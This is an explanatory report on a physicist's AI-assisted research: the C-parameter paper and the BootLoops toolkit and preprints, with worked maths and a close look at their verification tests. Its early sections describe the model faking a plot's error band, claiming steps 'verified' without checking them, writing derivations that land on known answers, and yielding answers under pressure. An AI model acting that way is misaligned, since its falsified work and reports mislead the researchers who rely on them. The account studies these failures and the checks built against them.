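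| Replaced a formula in the code with a simpler one | A program that gave the expected limit | Hours of debugging |
| Missed terms, as did GPT and Gemini | Agreement among three models | Schwartz's own check |
| Left repeated or forgotten sections, and guesses written up as derivations | Finished prose | Reading section by section |

The error band shows how hard such problems are to see. Theorists estimate the effect of neglected terms by varying energy scales that would not affect an exact calculation. Schwartz asked for three such variations, called hard, jet and soft. The model dropped the hard variation as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz himself points out that the corrected plot in the published paper looks much like the faked one.

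The simplified code passed a standard test, which checks that the resummed formula reduces to the ordinary one when resummation is switched off. But the model had written the resummed formula as the ordinary one multiplied by a suppression factor that equals 1 when resummation is off, so the code would have passed even if the factor was wrong when resummation was on.

After a few days of corrections, Schwartz asked the model to look again for mistakes. It found none, although the faked plot and the wrong central formula were still undiscovered. He attributes this to several of the model's habits. It wrote "verified" without having checked, tended to stop looking once it had found one error, and kept reverting to textbook conventions when the project used others. When he pressed it hard on a point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want.

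### The wrong central formula

Everything else in the paper follows from its factorization formula, which splits the probability of an event into factors. A hard function describes the creation of the three original particles. Three jet functions describe how each one splits into a narrow spray, and a soft function covers low-energy particles flying in any direction.

The draft of 22 December, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (Schwartz, 2025), takes its jet functions from the 2022 work on thrust and heavy jet mass. It presents this as "a key simplification", since only the soft function then needs a new calculation. Those jet functions depend on a jet only through its mass m, which grows as the jet spreads out. So the draft gives the increase in C as (8/3)m²/Q² for each jet, where Q is the total energy.

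The draft's formula fails when a jet splits into two particles within the plane of the event. The jet then has a mass, so the formula puts C above 3/4, but C can't exceed 3/4 because all the momenta still lie in a plane. The correct increase is (9/2)(m²/Q²) sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the plane of the event and the plane in which the jet splits, so the increase is zero in this case. The draft correctly stated that soft particles in the plane have no effect, but it did not apply the same reasoning to jets.

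Schwartz didn't spot the mistake right away either, and needed hours to confirm it. He then told the model, in one short prompt, that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. The model did so and recalculated the results that depended on it.

### Known answers at the end of false steps

The December draft contains other steps in which the arithmetic does not give the printed result. A reader could find these errors with a calculator.

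| Step | What the draft prints | What the arithmetic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Highest C for three particles | 2/9 × 3 = 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Cancellation of three logarithms, required for consistency | 0 | −13.8, or 4.6 after an unexplained change of sign (for c = 0.01 and a reference scale equal to Q) |
| A standard constant in the soft function | −4, after an extra factor of 4 | −1 |
| Increase in C per unit of m²/Q² | 8/3 | 27/4 |

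The first three printed results are what a specialist would expect. One of them, 3/4, is correct, but it comes from dividing 2/9 by 8/27, and the draft leaves out the 8/27. The fourth, 8/3, is a familiar number, but it doesn't belong there. The draft describes it as the result of an expansion, but the model probably took it from its notes on Catani and Webber's paper. Anthropic published those notes, and in them 8/3 is the factor used to rescale C − 3/4.

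A more technical example is a coefficient in the soft function. According to the draft, a direct calculation and a consistency condition both give 12C_F + 2β₀, or about 31. (C_F is a fixed number that measures how strongly quarks emit gluons, and β₀ describes how the force's strength changes with energy.) The published value, under somewhat different conventions, is about 12 and contains no β₀. A specialist might have been suspicious, because β₀ depends on the number of quark types, which should not matter when an event contains just one soft gluon. The two methods agreed, but the consistency condition had a wrong sign, and the direct calculation in the main text stops at a divergent integral and refers to an appendix for the answer.

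A model with access to the expected result can write steps that appear to reach it, so agreement with a known result is weak evidence that the derivation is correct.

### Which checks worked

Schwartz avoided this problem by working through the physics himself and not revealing the results to Claude (Pattison, 2026, *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*). Claude therefore could not adjust its work to match them. This matters even more with a model that yields under pressure, since a supervisor who reveals the expected answer is likely to get it back. The method also demands a lot of the supervisor, who has to be able to do the calculation.

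Asking the model about single steps worked better than asking it to find mistakes in general. When Schwartz asked it to derive the effect of soft particles from scratch, it found that an earlier version had asserted, without deriving it, that C grows in proportion to their energy. The derivation showed that the effect depends on the square of their momentum out of the plane. He also had to tell the model which of the field's standard cross-checks to run, such as testing whether the result is independent of arbitrary scales, and each one exposed bugs. The model took about five minutes to do a check that might take a student two weeks.

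The comparison with simulation was useful, but it could not reveal that the jet functions were wrong. EVENT2, an established program, generates random collision events according to the first two terms of the series. Just above the shoulder, its output can be compared with the predicted coefficients of ln²c and ln c. But the flawed draft and the published paper give the same two coefficients, which Catani and Webber had already found in 1997. The corrected theory has new ln 3 terms in the jet and soft functions, but they cancel in the sum that the simulation tests.

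GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, used for second opinions, caught some errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, a solution Claude then used. Schwartz took agreement among all three models as a good sign. But as in Hsu's case, the models sometimes failed in the same way. He found a few cases in which all three had missed terms, and none could deal correctly with a stray ln(4π) in a standard subtraction procedure.

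Schwartz also wrote a standing instruction that banned using phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" to skip steps. The model had to show the calculation or say that it did not know. He reports that such instructions helped a little, but not enough.

### What a reader of the published paper could detect

The paper's contributions statement credits Claude with all the calculations, the simulations, the figures and the manuscript, and Schwartz takes full responsibility for the content. The statement doesn't mention the private recalculation, which is the best reason to trust the result.

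Some of the drafting errors would have been nearly impossible to detect from outside. The faked error band is one example, because a plot doesn't show whether a variation was left out. The published version is easier to test because the paper lists each parameter's range and the 495 combinations used for the band. The paper also reports that the curve still has a small jump at C = 3/4, although a caption describes the crossing as smooth.

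*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* still contains several other problems that anyone who follows the algebra can see. For example, it gives the product of two jet directions as 3 in the main text and as 3/2, the correct value, in an appendix.

The derivation of the new jet rule is also muddled. In the text, φ is the angle from the event's plane, but in the equation for the particles' directions it is the angle from the perpendicular. The next step keeps only the in-plane part of the spread, which is the part that should drop out. The final rule is still correct, as the definition of C in terms of λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ confirms. Later results are unaffected because they use only averages over φ, which are the same either way.

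The most serious inconsistency is in the coefficient of ln²c. Let N = 2C_F + C_A, the combined tendency of the quark, the antiquark and the gluon to radiate (C_A is the gluon's counterpart of C_F). For the leading logarithm, the paper gives the jets a coefficient of +4N and the soft function −4N, but prints the sum as −8N instead of zero. Using −8N in the next equations would give a final coefficient of 2N. The paper prints N, which is Catani and Webber's value and the one that fits the simulation.

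The most likely explanation is that the soft function is missing a factor of two. The paper's own equation for how that function changes with scale requires −8N, which would make the sum −4N and the final coefficient N. The final formula is therefore probably right, but the printed derivation does not establish it. The resummed curve may be unaffected because it depends mainly on the scale equations, but a reader would need the program behind the plots to be sure.

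No correction or published comment on the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the paper is correct, because few people have a reason to redo a long derivation whose main coefficients were already known. Schwartz wrote in March that other physicists were using the paper and that a follow-up project would compare its results with experimental data. That comparison would test the predicted curve, but probably not the individual steps of the derivation.

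### Later models

The model that made all of these errors is now a year old. Schwartz placed Claude Opus 4.5 at the level of a second-year graduate student, about four months after GPT-5 had, in his view, mastered the coursework. He expected, by "blunt extrapolation", that models would reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. By March 2026 he was using LLMs in all his research, usually on four or five projects at once, though he had gone back to writing his papers himself. He said that many of the problems he was trying were ambitious and that most of these attempts failed.

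Other physicists were more reserved. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, accepted that the tools speed up some kinds of work but thought they did best in well-explored areas. A colleague of his had found them much less effective on higher-dimensional problems that few people have studied. He also pointed out that Schwartz's essay appeared on Anthropic's website and recommended a subscription. An anonymous reader asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked. Schwartz doesn't give that number in the essay, but he explains that he chose this problem because the method was established and the goal was clear. His success therefore gives little evidence of how well the tools would work in less well-defined research.

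At a Harvard panel in April 2026, scientists described research going up to ten times faster with AI. Pattison, who reported on the event, wrote that the AI systems still made errors and needed close supervision by experts. If Schwartz had spent 50 hours supervising each of the 36 BootLoops preprints he released that October, the total would have been 1,800 hours, or most of a working year.

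## The 36 BootLoops preprints and the test of their Feynman integrals

Schwartz could trust the C-parameter paper because he had done the calculation himself. Checking 36 papers that way was hardly practical, so the BootLoops project relies much more on tests that a computer can run. The strictest test applies to Feynman integrals, each of which contributes to the probability of a particle process. The project produced exact formulas for thirty of these integrals, and each formula had to match a separate numerical calculation to at least thirty digits.

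### Thirty-six preprints in three months

Schwartz released version 1.0 of BootLoops on 1 October 2026, the same day Anthropic published his essay about the project on its science blog. According to Sina's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), he and 19 collaborators started from about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in three months. The manuscripts cover 18 fields, including particle physics, cosmology, ecology, population genetics, economics and linguistics.

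The paper describing the toolkit is on arXiv. It cites 17 other preprints as companion papers, all on the project's own website. Corrections to those preprints can be harder to find, because a website's owner can replace a file without leaving a record, whereas arXiv keeps every version of a paper. The economics project had already come out in September as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

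Six of the 17 companion papers have co-authors who work in the paper's field. Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis co-authored two papers on evolutionary trees, and Lewis helped develop one of the sampling methods that those papers aim to replace. The other four were written with Subhabrata Sen (statistical mixtures), Martin Hemberg (gene activity in single cells), Michael Desai (population genetics) and David Johnston (the rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere).

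Schwartz is the sole author of the remaining eleven. Three are about Feynman integrals, one is about string theory and two describe software, all in or near his own field. The other five concern clinical trials, Medicare's quality ratings, the US ozone limit, the authorship of disputed texts and the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book that nobody has deciphered. The lack of a specialist co-author is more worrying for these five. Sina reports that when Claude announced a breakthrough in physics, Schwartz could tell at once whether it was real, and often it was nonsense. In unfamiliar fields he had no way to object. Some of the 23 people he thanks for "advice and collaboration" may have helped with these papers.

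Schwartz says that he wrote the toolkit paper with help from Claude Fable 5.1, and that AI wrote the BootLoops package except for its modified copies of public programs. He takes full responsibility for both. Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid for the project, though he says that it is not an official Anthropic project and that the company does not endorse the results. This funding is a reason to be careful with judgments about which results are new or important, but it matters less for an integral that anyone can recompute.

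### What Claude does and what the programs do

BootLoops is a harness, the layer of software through which someone operates a model. It consists of programs for exact and high-precision calculation, and instructions for when a model should use each one and how it should test the output. The project adopted or translated some of these from public programs, so that no required step needs a commercial licence. Most are new, including about a hundred for the Feynman integrals alone, many of which implement methods that researchers had published without code. Other models can use the toolkit too. It is open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it, according to Goodtech's *Cessez d'apprendre Python*.

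Schwartz set the targets and standards. Claude, running as an agent, planned each calculation and chose the programs for it. If a program was missing, Claude wrote one, tested it on cases with known answers and added it to the toolkit. Its first job was to combine methods scattered across several programming languages. Sina reports that Claude then reproduced the results of one of Schwartz's old papers in about 20 minutes. Schwartz had spent weeks writing the original program. Claude pointed out an inefficient step in it and supplied a better algorithm that he had not known about.

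In this arrangement, programs rather than Claude compute every number and symbol. That removes one failing of the C-parameter project, in which Claude invented coefficients and reported them as verified. But Schwartz's claim that "no result rests on the model's judgment" goes too far, because Claude decides which functions the answer may contain and writes much of the code that computes it. Claude also wrote the programs that check the other programs, including the one that confirms that an integral matches its diagram. A mistake in any of these choices or programs can make the result wrong even if Claude invents no numbers.

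### From a diagram to a formula

A Feynman diagram shows particles as lines that meet at points. Where the lines form a closed loop, the momentum running around it can have any value, so the calculation has to add up all of them. Apart from constant factors, a diagram with L loops and N internal lines gives

I = ∫ dᵈk₁ … dᵈk_L / (D₁D₂ … D_N), with D_j = q_j² − m_j²

Each k is the momentum in one loop, and d is the number of space-time dimensions. Line j carries momentum q_j and has mass m_j. The result depends on the masses and on the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles, which physicists write together as s.

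Solving one of the hardest of these integrals can be enough for a PhD thesis. But a formula is easy to check once someone has it, because programs can evaluate most such integrals numerically to hundreds of digits. Schwartz's method starts with a list of functions that could appear in the answer, then uses physical constraints and these numerical values to determine how much of each is present. Physicists call this a bootstrap, after an approach from the 1950s and 60s that tried to determine particle processes from general principles alone.

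A much simpler integral, with a single variable x, shows the steps:

G(s) = s ∫₀^∞ ln(1 + x) / [x(x + s)] dx

The method starts by finding where the answer can be singular, meaning it blows up or stops being smooth. For positive s, the integrand has no singularities inside the range of integration. The answer can be singular only when x + s vanishes at the end of the range, which happens at s = 0, or at the same x as 1 + x, which happens at s = 1. For an actual Feynman integral, BootLoops works out the possible singular values from the diagram.

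The singularities limit the functions that can appear. Functions with singularities only at 0 and 1 include ln s, ln(1 − s) and the dilogarithm, Li₂(x) = x + x²/4 + x³/9 + …. For an integral of this complexity, the full list is ln²s, ln s × ln(1 − s), ln²(1 − s), Li₂(1 − s) and π². The answer is a sum of these five, each with an unknown coefficient.

Constraints then remove most of the unknowns. G is smooth at s = 1, so neither term with ln(1 − s) can appear. G goes to zero as s goes to zero, so ln²s can't appear either. The remaining two terms must cancel at s = 0, and since Li₂(1) = π²/6, G must be a multiple of π²/6 − Li₂(1 − s).

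Numerical integration at s = 1 gives 1.644934…, which is π²/6, so the multiple is 1. This completes the formula, which can then be tested at a value of s not used to derive it. At s = 1/2, the formula and numerical integration both give 1.062694.

For a real integral, the constraints typically leave 100 to 1,000 coefficients undetermined, although they often fix the whole answer when the functions are simpler. Many integrals with two or more loops need less familiar functions, such as elliptic functions, which in a simple case give the exact period of a pendulum. Others need functions from K3 surfaces and Calabi–Yau manifolds, geometric objects that string theorists also study. Sina says that Claude used only the simplest logarithms until Schwartz pushed it towards elliptic functions. As far as he knew, nobody had found an elliptic Feynman integral by bootstrap alone before.

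The precise numbers mostly come from a method called auxiliary-mass flow. Integration by parts first produces linear relations among one diagram's thousands or even millions of integrals, and a reduction program uses these relations to express all the integrals in terms of a small set. The method then gives the particles in the loops an extra, fictitious mass. When this mass is very large, the integrals are simple. A differential equation describes how they change as the mass shrinks, and solving it down to zero mass gives the original integrals.

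Some integrals cannot be fitted in this way. For those, BootLoops solves a differential equation in s, starting from a point where the answer is known exactly. The bootstrap produced 24 of the 30 integrals, and the differential equation method produced the other six.

### Why a fit needs spare digits

In the example, recognising 9.869604… as π² was easy. With more constants, the program has to search for an integer relation. Given numbers x₁ to x_n, it looks for integers a₁ to a_n, not all zero, such that

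a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_nx_n = 0

to the available precision. The standard algorithms, PSLQ and LLL, find such integers or establish that none exist below a chosen size.

They can also find relations that are not real. To seven digits, π⁴ + π⁵ and e⁶ are both 403.4288, but they differ in the eighth. The match is a coincidence. So many short expressions can be written with π and e that a few come close to each other.

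If each of ten coefficients can be any whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, there are 2,001¹⁰, or about 10³³, possible combinations. For constants of ordinary size, the sums are spread over a few thousand on either side of zero, so the closest will probably miss zero by only about 10⁻²⁹ or 10⁻³⁰ by chance. Since individual terms can be as large as 1,000, this means they cancel to about 33 digits. Someone who knows the constants to 33 digits should therefore expect to find an apparent relation even if no real one exists. With 60 digits, the expected number of chance relations falls to about 10³³ × 10⁻⁶⁰, or 10⁻²⁷.

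Schwartz accepts a relation only if its coefficients are far smaller than the largest that the available digits could support. The relation must also come out the same at two working precisions, because a chance relation usually breaks down when more digits are used. Finally, the program must recover a known relation planted as a control, because a program that misses it can't be trusted when it reports that no relation exists.

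### The acceptance test

Once the method has produced a candidate formula F, BootLoops compares it with a numerical value I_num that took no part in finding it. The comparison uses held-out points, values of s that the project kept back from every step of the derivation. The formula passes if

|F(s_k) − I_num(s_k)| / |I_num(s_k)| < 10⁻³⁰ for every held-out point s_k

and if it does so at two working precisions. Thirty digits is the minimum, and many of the comparisons go to sixty or a hundred.

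Schwartz's "BootLoops standard" also requires an explicit formula that a separate program can evaluate at any point and to any precision without using auxiliary-mass flow. Without these conditions, a program that only integrated numerically and returned the digits would pass. Sina reports that the project's website presents the standard as a guard against cheating by the AI, which cannot fake thirty digits. By this account, anyone with a laptop can run two scripts and compare the results.

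The test is much harder to pass by adjusting the result than the checks in the C-parameter project were. In that project, Claude tuned parameters until plots agreed, which is possible when only two or three digits are visible on a plot. A formula with a few hundred fixed coefficients can't be adjusted to agree to thirty digits at a point that wasn't used to find them. Readers can also choose their own points, so they don't have to trust the author that a point was held out.

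Testing at new points doesn't catch every false fit. If a formula contains the constant e⁶ as an overall factor and the program has misidentified it as π⁴ + π⁵, the formula is wrong by about 4 parts in 100 million at every value of s. A test that demands seven digits would pass it however many points it used. The only way to expose the error is to compare more digits than the fit used. Schwartz recognises this elsewhere in the paper, where he requires validation "to many digits of precision beyond what was used in the computation". A formula tested to a hundred digits has usually been checked well beyond the digits used in the fit. For one tested to just over thirty, the margin depends on how many digits the fit used, and the paper's table of results gives only the digits of the comparison.

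### The thirty integrals

All thirty integrals passed. They have between one and four loops, and the least precise comparison still agrees to 33 digits.

| Functions in the formula | Integrals | Fewest digits of agreement with an independent value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms and their relatives | 8 | 66 |
| Elliptic functions | 17 | 37 |
| Functions from K3 surfaces | 2 | 47 |
| Functions from Calabi–Yau manifolds | 2 | 45 |
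| Logarithms and their relatives, with a K3 surface in a simpler part of the diagram | 1 | 33 |

Other physicists had already computed fifteen of the integrals, and the BootLoops results match the published answers for all fifteen. Schwartz says the project used the published formulas only for the final comparison. Claude had probably seen many of these formulas in training, but this hardly matters for correctness, since a remembered formula still has to match the numbers.

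These fifteen cases are the best evidence that the method works in general. A systematic mistake, such as a wrong overall factor in the numerical program, would probably have shown up in at least one of them. But they can't establish a very low error rate, because a method that failed in one case out of ten would still get all fifteen right about a fifth of the time. They also weren't blind trials, because a disagreement with a published result would have led Schwartz and Claude to look for the bug.

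Schwartz found no earlier computation of the other fifteen. These include several contributions to the scattering of light by light and one to the production of a pair of W bosons, which carry part of the weak force.

For two of the known integrals, the digit counts in the paper measure agreement with the published formulas, although separate numerical comparisons reached 72 and at least 89 digits. Two other integrals are listed with 195 and 197 digits, the precision to which ball arithmetic confirmed the formula's identification, but independent checks reached only 47 and 45 digits.

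The thirty entries cover fewer than thirty different diagrams, because five are versions of the "sunrise", in which three lines connect two points, with different masses or at a higher order of approximation. Some formulas hold only for particular masses, and the one for W bosons holds only along a line of momentum values. "Closed form" here includes exact formulas in named functions and constants, but a formula can also contain the integral that defines a constant if the search finds no familiar name for it.

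The entries are numbered up to 35, but five numbers are missing, and the toolkit paper doesn't explain why. Schwartz says that when an integral could not pass the test, the project reported whatever it had established instead, so the missing numbers may belong to such integrals.

### What a chance of one in 10³⁰ leaves out

According to Schwartz, the probability that two independently computed numbers agree to thirty digits by coincidence is about 10⁻³⁰, and each acceptance is a hypothesis test at that level. He is right about coincidence. Even an agent that tried a million unrelated wrong formulas would have only about one chance in 10²⁴ of a match.

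The figure can't reveal an error that affects both sides of the comparison. If the integral in the earlier example should contain s but somebody enters 2s at the start, the formula and the numerical program will both use 2s and agree to any number of digits. At s = 1/2 they will both give 1.645, although the right answer is 1.063. The same thing can happen in a real diagram if a mass ends up on the wrong line. BootLoops checks each integral against its diagram before the calculation starts, but it does so with a program written for the project.

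Auxiliary-mass flow also supplies both the values used for fitting and, in most cases, the values used for the test. The test values come from a separate reduction, which guards against mistakes in the reduction step but not in the program that solves the differential equation. That program is a modified copy of a public one, and the project rebuilt its equation solver to handle very high precision.

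The search would probably expose a random bug in the solver, because it would find no formula with simple coefficients that fit the faulty values. The dangerous errors, such as a wrong mass, sign or factor of two, turn one sensible integral into another. The fifteen known integrals make a general error of this kind unlikely, so the main risk is a mistake in the definition of a particular new integral.

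Matching more digits does not reduce that risk. If, for illustration, one definition in a hundred contained such a slip, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the fifteen new integrals was wrong, whether thirty digits matched or three hundred.

An unrelated program would help much more. BootLoops includes two, pySecDec and FIESTA, which it keeps because they share no code with the rest. They calculate an integral by summing the integrand's values at many points, and usually give only a few digits. But if a physicist entered the diagram into one of them from scratch, six matching digits would be better evidence that the integral was defined correctly than another seventy from auxiliary-mass flow.

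The choice of held-out points also matters, as the choice of angle did for the pendulum. Many of these functions have more than one possible value in some ranges of s, and the formula has to give the right one. If all the held-out points lie in one range, the test will miss a wrong value in another.

Schwartz writes that the evidence is numerical and that integrals computed in this way "do not constitute a symbolic proof". Physicists have long accepted such evidence. One precedent he cites is Stefano Laporta's high-precision calculation, published in 2017, of a four-loop contribution to the electron's magnetism.

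### Outside checks so far

By early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent recalculation of any of the fifteen new integrals, and there seem to be no corrections or withdrawals. The press coverage doesn't provide an independent check either. Sina's long article largely follows Schwartz's own account, and Goodtech describes the toolkit's calculations as exact and verifiable, which doesn't mean that anyone has verified them.

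Two months is a short time for such work, and theorists have a lot to read. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports an "explosion of new papers" as physicists hand their calculations to models. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps agents running almost around the clock, and Kagan-Kans writes that Schwartz uses them even more aggressively.

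Running the project's scripts again would be quick but would repeat any error in the definitions. Using the new integrals to predict the outcome of an experiment would be a more demanding test. The family that contains the W-boson integral has 76 basic integrals, 23 of them new, and a prediction has to combine many of these. Individual integrals often contain infinite terms that must cancel in the total, and a wrong integral can prevent the cancellation.

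## The other BootLoops preprints: proofs, exact statistics and claims about the world

The thirty-digit test applies only to integrals. Most of the other BootLoops preprints use the toolkit's methods in biology, statistics, public health or history, where a paper can be wrong in other ways. The table groups the main subjects by the kind of claim that is central, though several preprints make more than one kind.

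| Central claim | Subjects | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The Watson integral | A false step in the argument |
| An exact number, or one with proven error bounds | Evolutionary trees, statistical mixtures, gene activity, population genetics | A different value from an independent program with the same inputs |
| A complete list | String theory vacua, outcomes of clinical trials | A case missing from the list |
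| A claim about the world | The Voynich manuscript, early oxygen, Medicare ratings, the ozone limit, disputed authorship | Other data, or a model or reading of the rules that fits better |

In the toolkit paper, Schwartz states results only for the Feynman integrals and the Watson integral. For the other subjects, he describes the calculation and leaves the findings to the companion preprints.

### A proof that no simple formula exists

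Imagine a walker on an endless three-dimensional grid who steps at random along one of the three axes. The chance of ever returning to the start depends on how often the walker chooses each axis, and it follows from the Watson integral:

W(a,b,c;w) = (1/π³) ∫₀^π ∫₀^π ∫₀^π dθ₁ dθ₂ dθ₃ / (w − a cos θ₁ − b cos θ₂ − c cos θ₃)

Here a, b and c are the rates for the three axes, and a larger w gives less weight to later returns. The mathematician G. N. Watson solved the case of equal rates in 1939. *Dyadic Resolvent Representations of Self-Adjoint Operators* (2026) gives the answer in a form equivalent to

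W(1,1,1;3) = √6/(96π³) × Γ(1/24) Γ(5/24) Γ(7/24) Γ(11/24) ≈ 0.5055

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average number of visits to the starting point, including the first, is three times this number, or 1.516. The chance of returning is 1 − 1/1.516, about 34 per cent.

Such formulas are useful in later proofs. *Upper and lower bounds for the critical point* (2026), which concerns a simple model of a magnet, derives proven bounds on the same constant from its formula in complete elliptic integrals, a standard family of functions. When two of the rates are equal, W is still a product of two such integrals. Nobody knew whether a formula of this kind also existed when all three rates differ, and Schwartz reports a proof that it does not.

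The proof compares differential equations in w. A complete elliptic integral f satisfies a linear equation of order 2, so f″ is a combination of f and f′. If g also satisfies such an equation, every derivative of the product fg is a combination of four functions: fg, f′g, fg′ and f′g′. The product and its first four derivatives are five combinations of these four functions, so they must satisfy a linear relation, which is a differential equation of order at most 4. But the shortest equation for W at general rates has order 5, so W cannot be such a product. Schwartz's result also covers products with an algebraic factor in front.

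Claude first found an order-5 equation that fitted the series coefficients of W. A fit to a finite number of coefficients proves nothing, so the next step was to prove the equation by a method called creative telescoping. A walk along a single line shows how this works. Its integral is

f(w) = (1/π) ∫₀^π dθ / (w − cos θ)

and the equation to prove is (w² − 1)f′ + wf = 0. Putting 1/(w − cos θ) in place of f on the left-hand side gives exactly

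−d/dθ [sin θ / (w − cos θ)]

The integral of a derivative is the difference between the original function's values at the two endpoints. Both values are zero here because sin 0 and sin π are zero, so f satisfies the equation. A reader can confirm the identity by differentiating, without knowing how anyone found it. The expressions for the Watson integral are much longer, but an ordinary computer algebra program can differentiate them too, so readers don't have to trust Claude on this point.

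The identity shows that W satisfies the order-5 equation, but it doesn't rule out an equation of lower order. To do that, Schwartz relies on a proof that the order-5 equation is irreducible at general rates, meaning that it does not break up into equations of lower order. He also reports that its differential Galois group, which describes the symmetries among its solutions, is the full group SO(5). This rules out any formula for W built from solutions of order-2 equations. A program written for BootLoops produced the irreducibility proof, so specialists should examine this step most closely. Running the program with two equal rates would be a useful control. A formula exists in that case, so the program would be faulty if it still ruled one out.

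The full paper, by Schwartz with the mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm, was still in preparation in October 2026. The toolkit paper includes neither the order-5 equation nor the identity, so its readers have only an outline of the proof.

The theorem also does not rule out other kinds of formula. Schwartz reports that W has a closed form in gamma values for one special choice of rates. *Lattice Green's function of the hyperkagome lattice* (2026) proves that the corresponding integral on a different grid has a closed form in modular functions, which have unusually many symmetries.

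### Numbers with guaranteed digits

When a paper's result is a number, rounding errors can spoil it even if the formula is right, as in Muller's recurrence, where ordinary arithmetic gives 100 instead of about 6.0000000161. The general solution explains why:

x(n) = (A·5ⁿ⁺¹ + B·6ⁿ⁺¹ + C·100ⁿ⁺¹) / (A·5ⁿ + B·6ⁿ + C·100ⁿ)

The starting values 2 and −4 correspond to A = 4, B = −3 and C = 0, so the terms approach 6. But any rounding error makes C slightly different from zero. After a hundred steps, the C term has grown by a factor of (100/6)¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²², relative to the rest, so the calculation requires more than 120 digits.

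Ball arithmetic stores each number as a midpoint and a radius, such as 6.00 ± 0.01. Every operation returns a ball wide enough to contain the exact answer for any values inside the input balls. At 16 or 50 digits of precision, the balls in Muller's recurrence widen until the program has to divide by a ball that contains zero. The radius then becomes infinite, so although the midpoint is still 100, none of its digits are guaranteed to be correct. When Schwartz asked for 16 correct digits, the project's program, Baller, raised its working precision from 30 to 240 digits and returned 6.0000000160995649.

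The guaranteed error can be much larger than the real one. At 50 digits, for example, the thirtieth term is correct to about 15 digits, but its radius is three millionths. This happens because ball arithmetic treats repeated uses of the same quantity as unrelated. If x is 1 ± 0.1, then x − x is exactly zero, but ball arithmetic returns 0 ± 0.2. In one of the project's statistical calculations, hundreds of factors depended on the same parameter, and the result had a width of 10²² when the true variation was only a few hundred. To avoid this, Schwartz writes the dependence on the shared parameter as a series with a proven bound on the remainder, so that terms can cancel before the balls widen.

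A ball that is too wide is useless, but it still contains the true value. The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so a mistyped formula produces a narrow ball around the wrong number. *Sign patterns of real powers of infinite products* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses the same ball-arithmetic library as BootLoops, shows how to guard against this. It reports that every exact computation and bound was checked a second time, independently of the original code, and that each bound was compared with exact data that would have exposed a wrong one.

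### Exact evidence for evolutionary trees

Biologists work out how species are related by comparing DNA at matching positions, called sites. Schwartz and the biologists Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis calculate how strongly such data support each possible family tree. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over whatever the hypothesis leaves unknown.

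Schwartz illustrates it with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of any particular sequence is 1/1024. If its bias is unknown and every value is equally likely, the average probability of a particular sequence with eight heads is 1/495. The data are therefore about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, which statisticians usually regard as weak evidence.

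The unknowns for a tree are its branch lengths, measured in expected changes per site. In the Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest model of DNA change, all changes among the four bases are equally likely. Along a branch of length t, a base stays the same with probability (1 + 3x)/4 and changes to each of the other three bases with probability (1 − x)/4, where x = e^(−4t/3).

The smallest example has two species and one branch. Suppose the species match at two sites and differ at a third. If every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of the second species' bases, given the first's, is

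∫₀¹ [(1 + 3x)/4]² × (1 − x)/4 dx = 9/256

This fraction is exact, with no rounding or sampling error. The same principle applies to four species, which have three possible trees with five branches each, but the numerators and denominators become enormous. BootLoops rebuilds each fraction from remainders after division by many prime numbers. It does this twice with different primes, requires the results to agree, and compares them with a separate numerical integration. Exact results can also show that two trees have precisely equal support, which sampling cannot establish.

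All of this depends on the prior, the assumption about branch lengths made before seeing the data. Treating every x as equally likely means assuming an average of 0.75 changes per site on each branch. This keeps the algebra simple, but it gives only a 1.3 per cent probability to a branch shorter than 0.01, even though closely related species can be separated by branches that short. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) used a prior with an average of 0.1 in its runs of MrBayes, a standard sampling program. With that prior, the evidence in the three-site example is exactly 191/9044, or about 0.021, compared with about 0.035 under the first prior. Both answers are calculated exactly, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

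Part of this effect cancels when rival trees share a prior, but how much remains depends on the data. The exact method also works with other exponential priors, so readers can test a ranking of trees by repeating the calculation with several average branch lengths.

The model may not suit the data either. Jukes–Cantor assumes that all sites change at the same rate, but in real DNA they often don't. For richer models, BootLoops returns proven bounds instead of an exact fraction. The assumption of a single tree can also be wrong. *Phylogenetic Inference and the Stickiness of Fréchet Means* (2026), which analyses 424 gene trees for 14 mammals, explains that different genes can give different trees, partly because of statistical error and partly for biological reasons.

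*Mixing efficiency of trans-model Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2026) uses one stretch of primate DNA to calculate a probability of 0.526 that humans and chimpanzees are closest relatives, 0.438 for chimpanzees and gorillas, and 0.035 for humans and gorillas. Exact arithmetic could supply more digits, but choosing between the first two with confidence would take more DNA. The exact calculation is also limited to four or five species, because the computation required rises steeply with each one added.

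### Lists that must be complete

Other preprints depend on having examined every possible case. Schwartz requires an identity that the full list satisfies and a partial list cannot.

A small example is the number of ways to draw lines between three labelled points. Each of the three pairs of points either has a line or doesn't, so there are 2³ = 8 drawings. Without the labels, only four shapes remain, with zero, one, two or three lines. They account for 1, 3, 3 and 1 of the drawings, which add up to 8, so no shape is missing. If a program missed the shape with two lines, its total would be 5. The listed shapes must also all be different, because a program that missed the one-line shape but listed the two-line shape twice would still reach 8.

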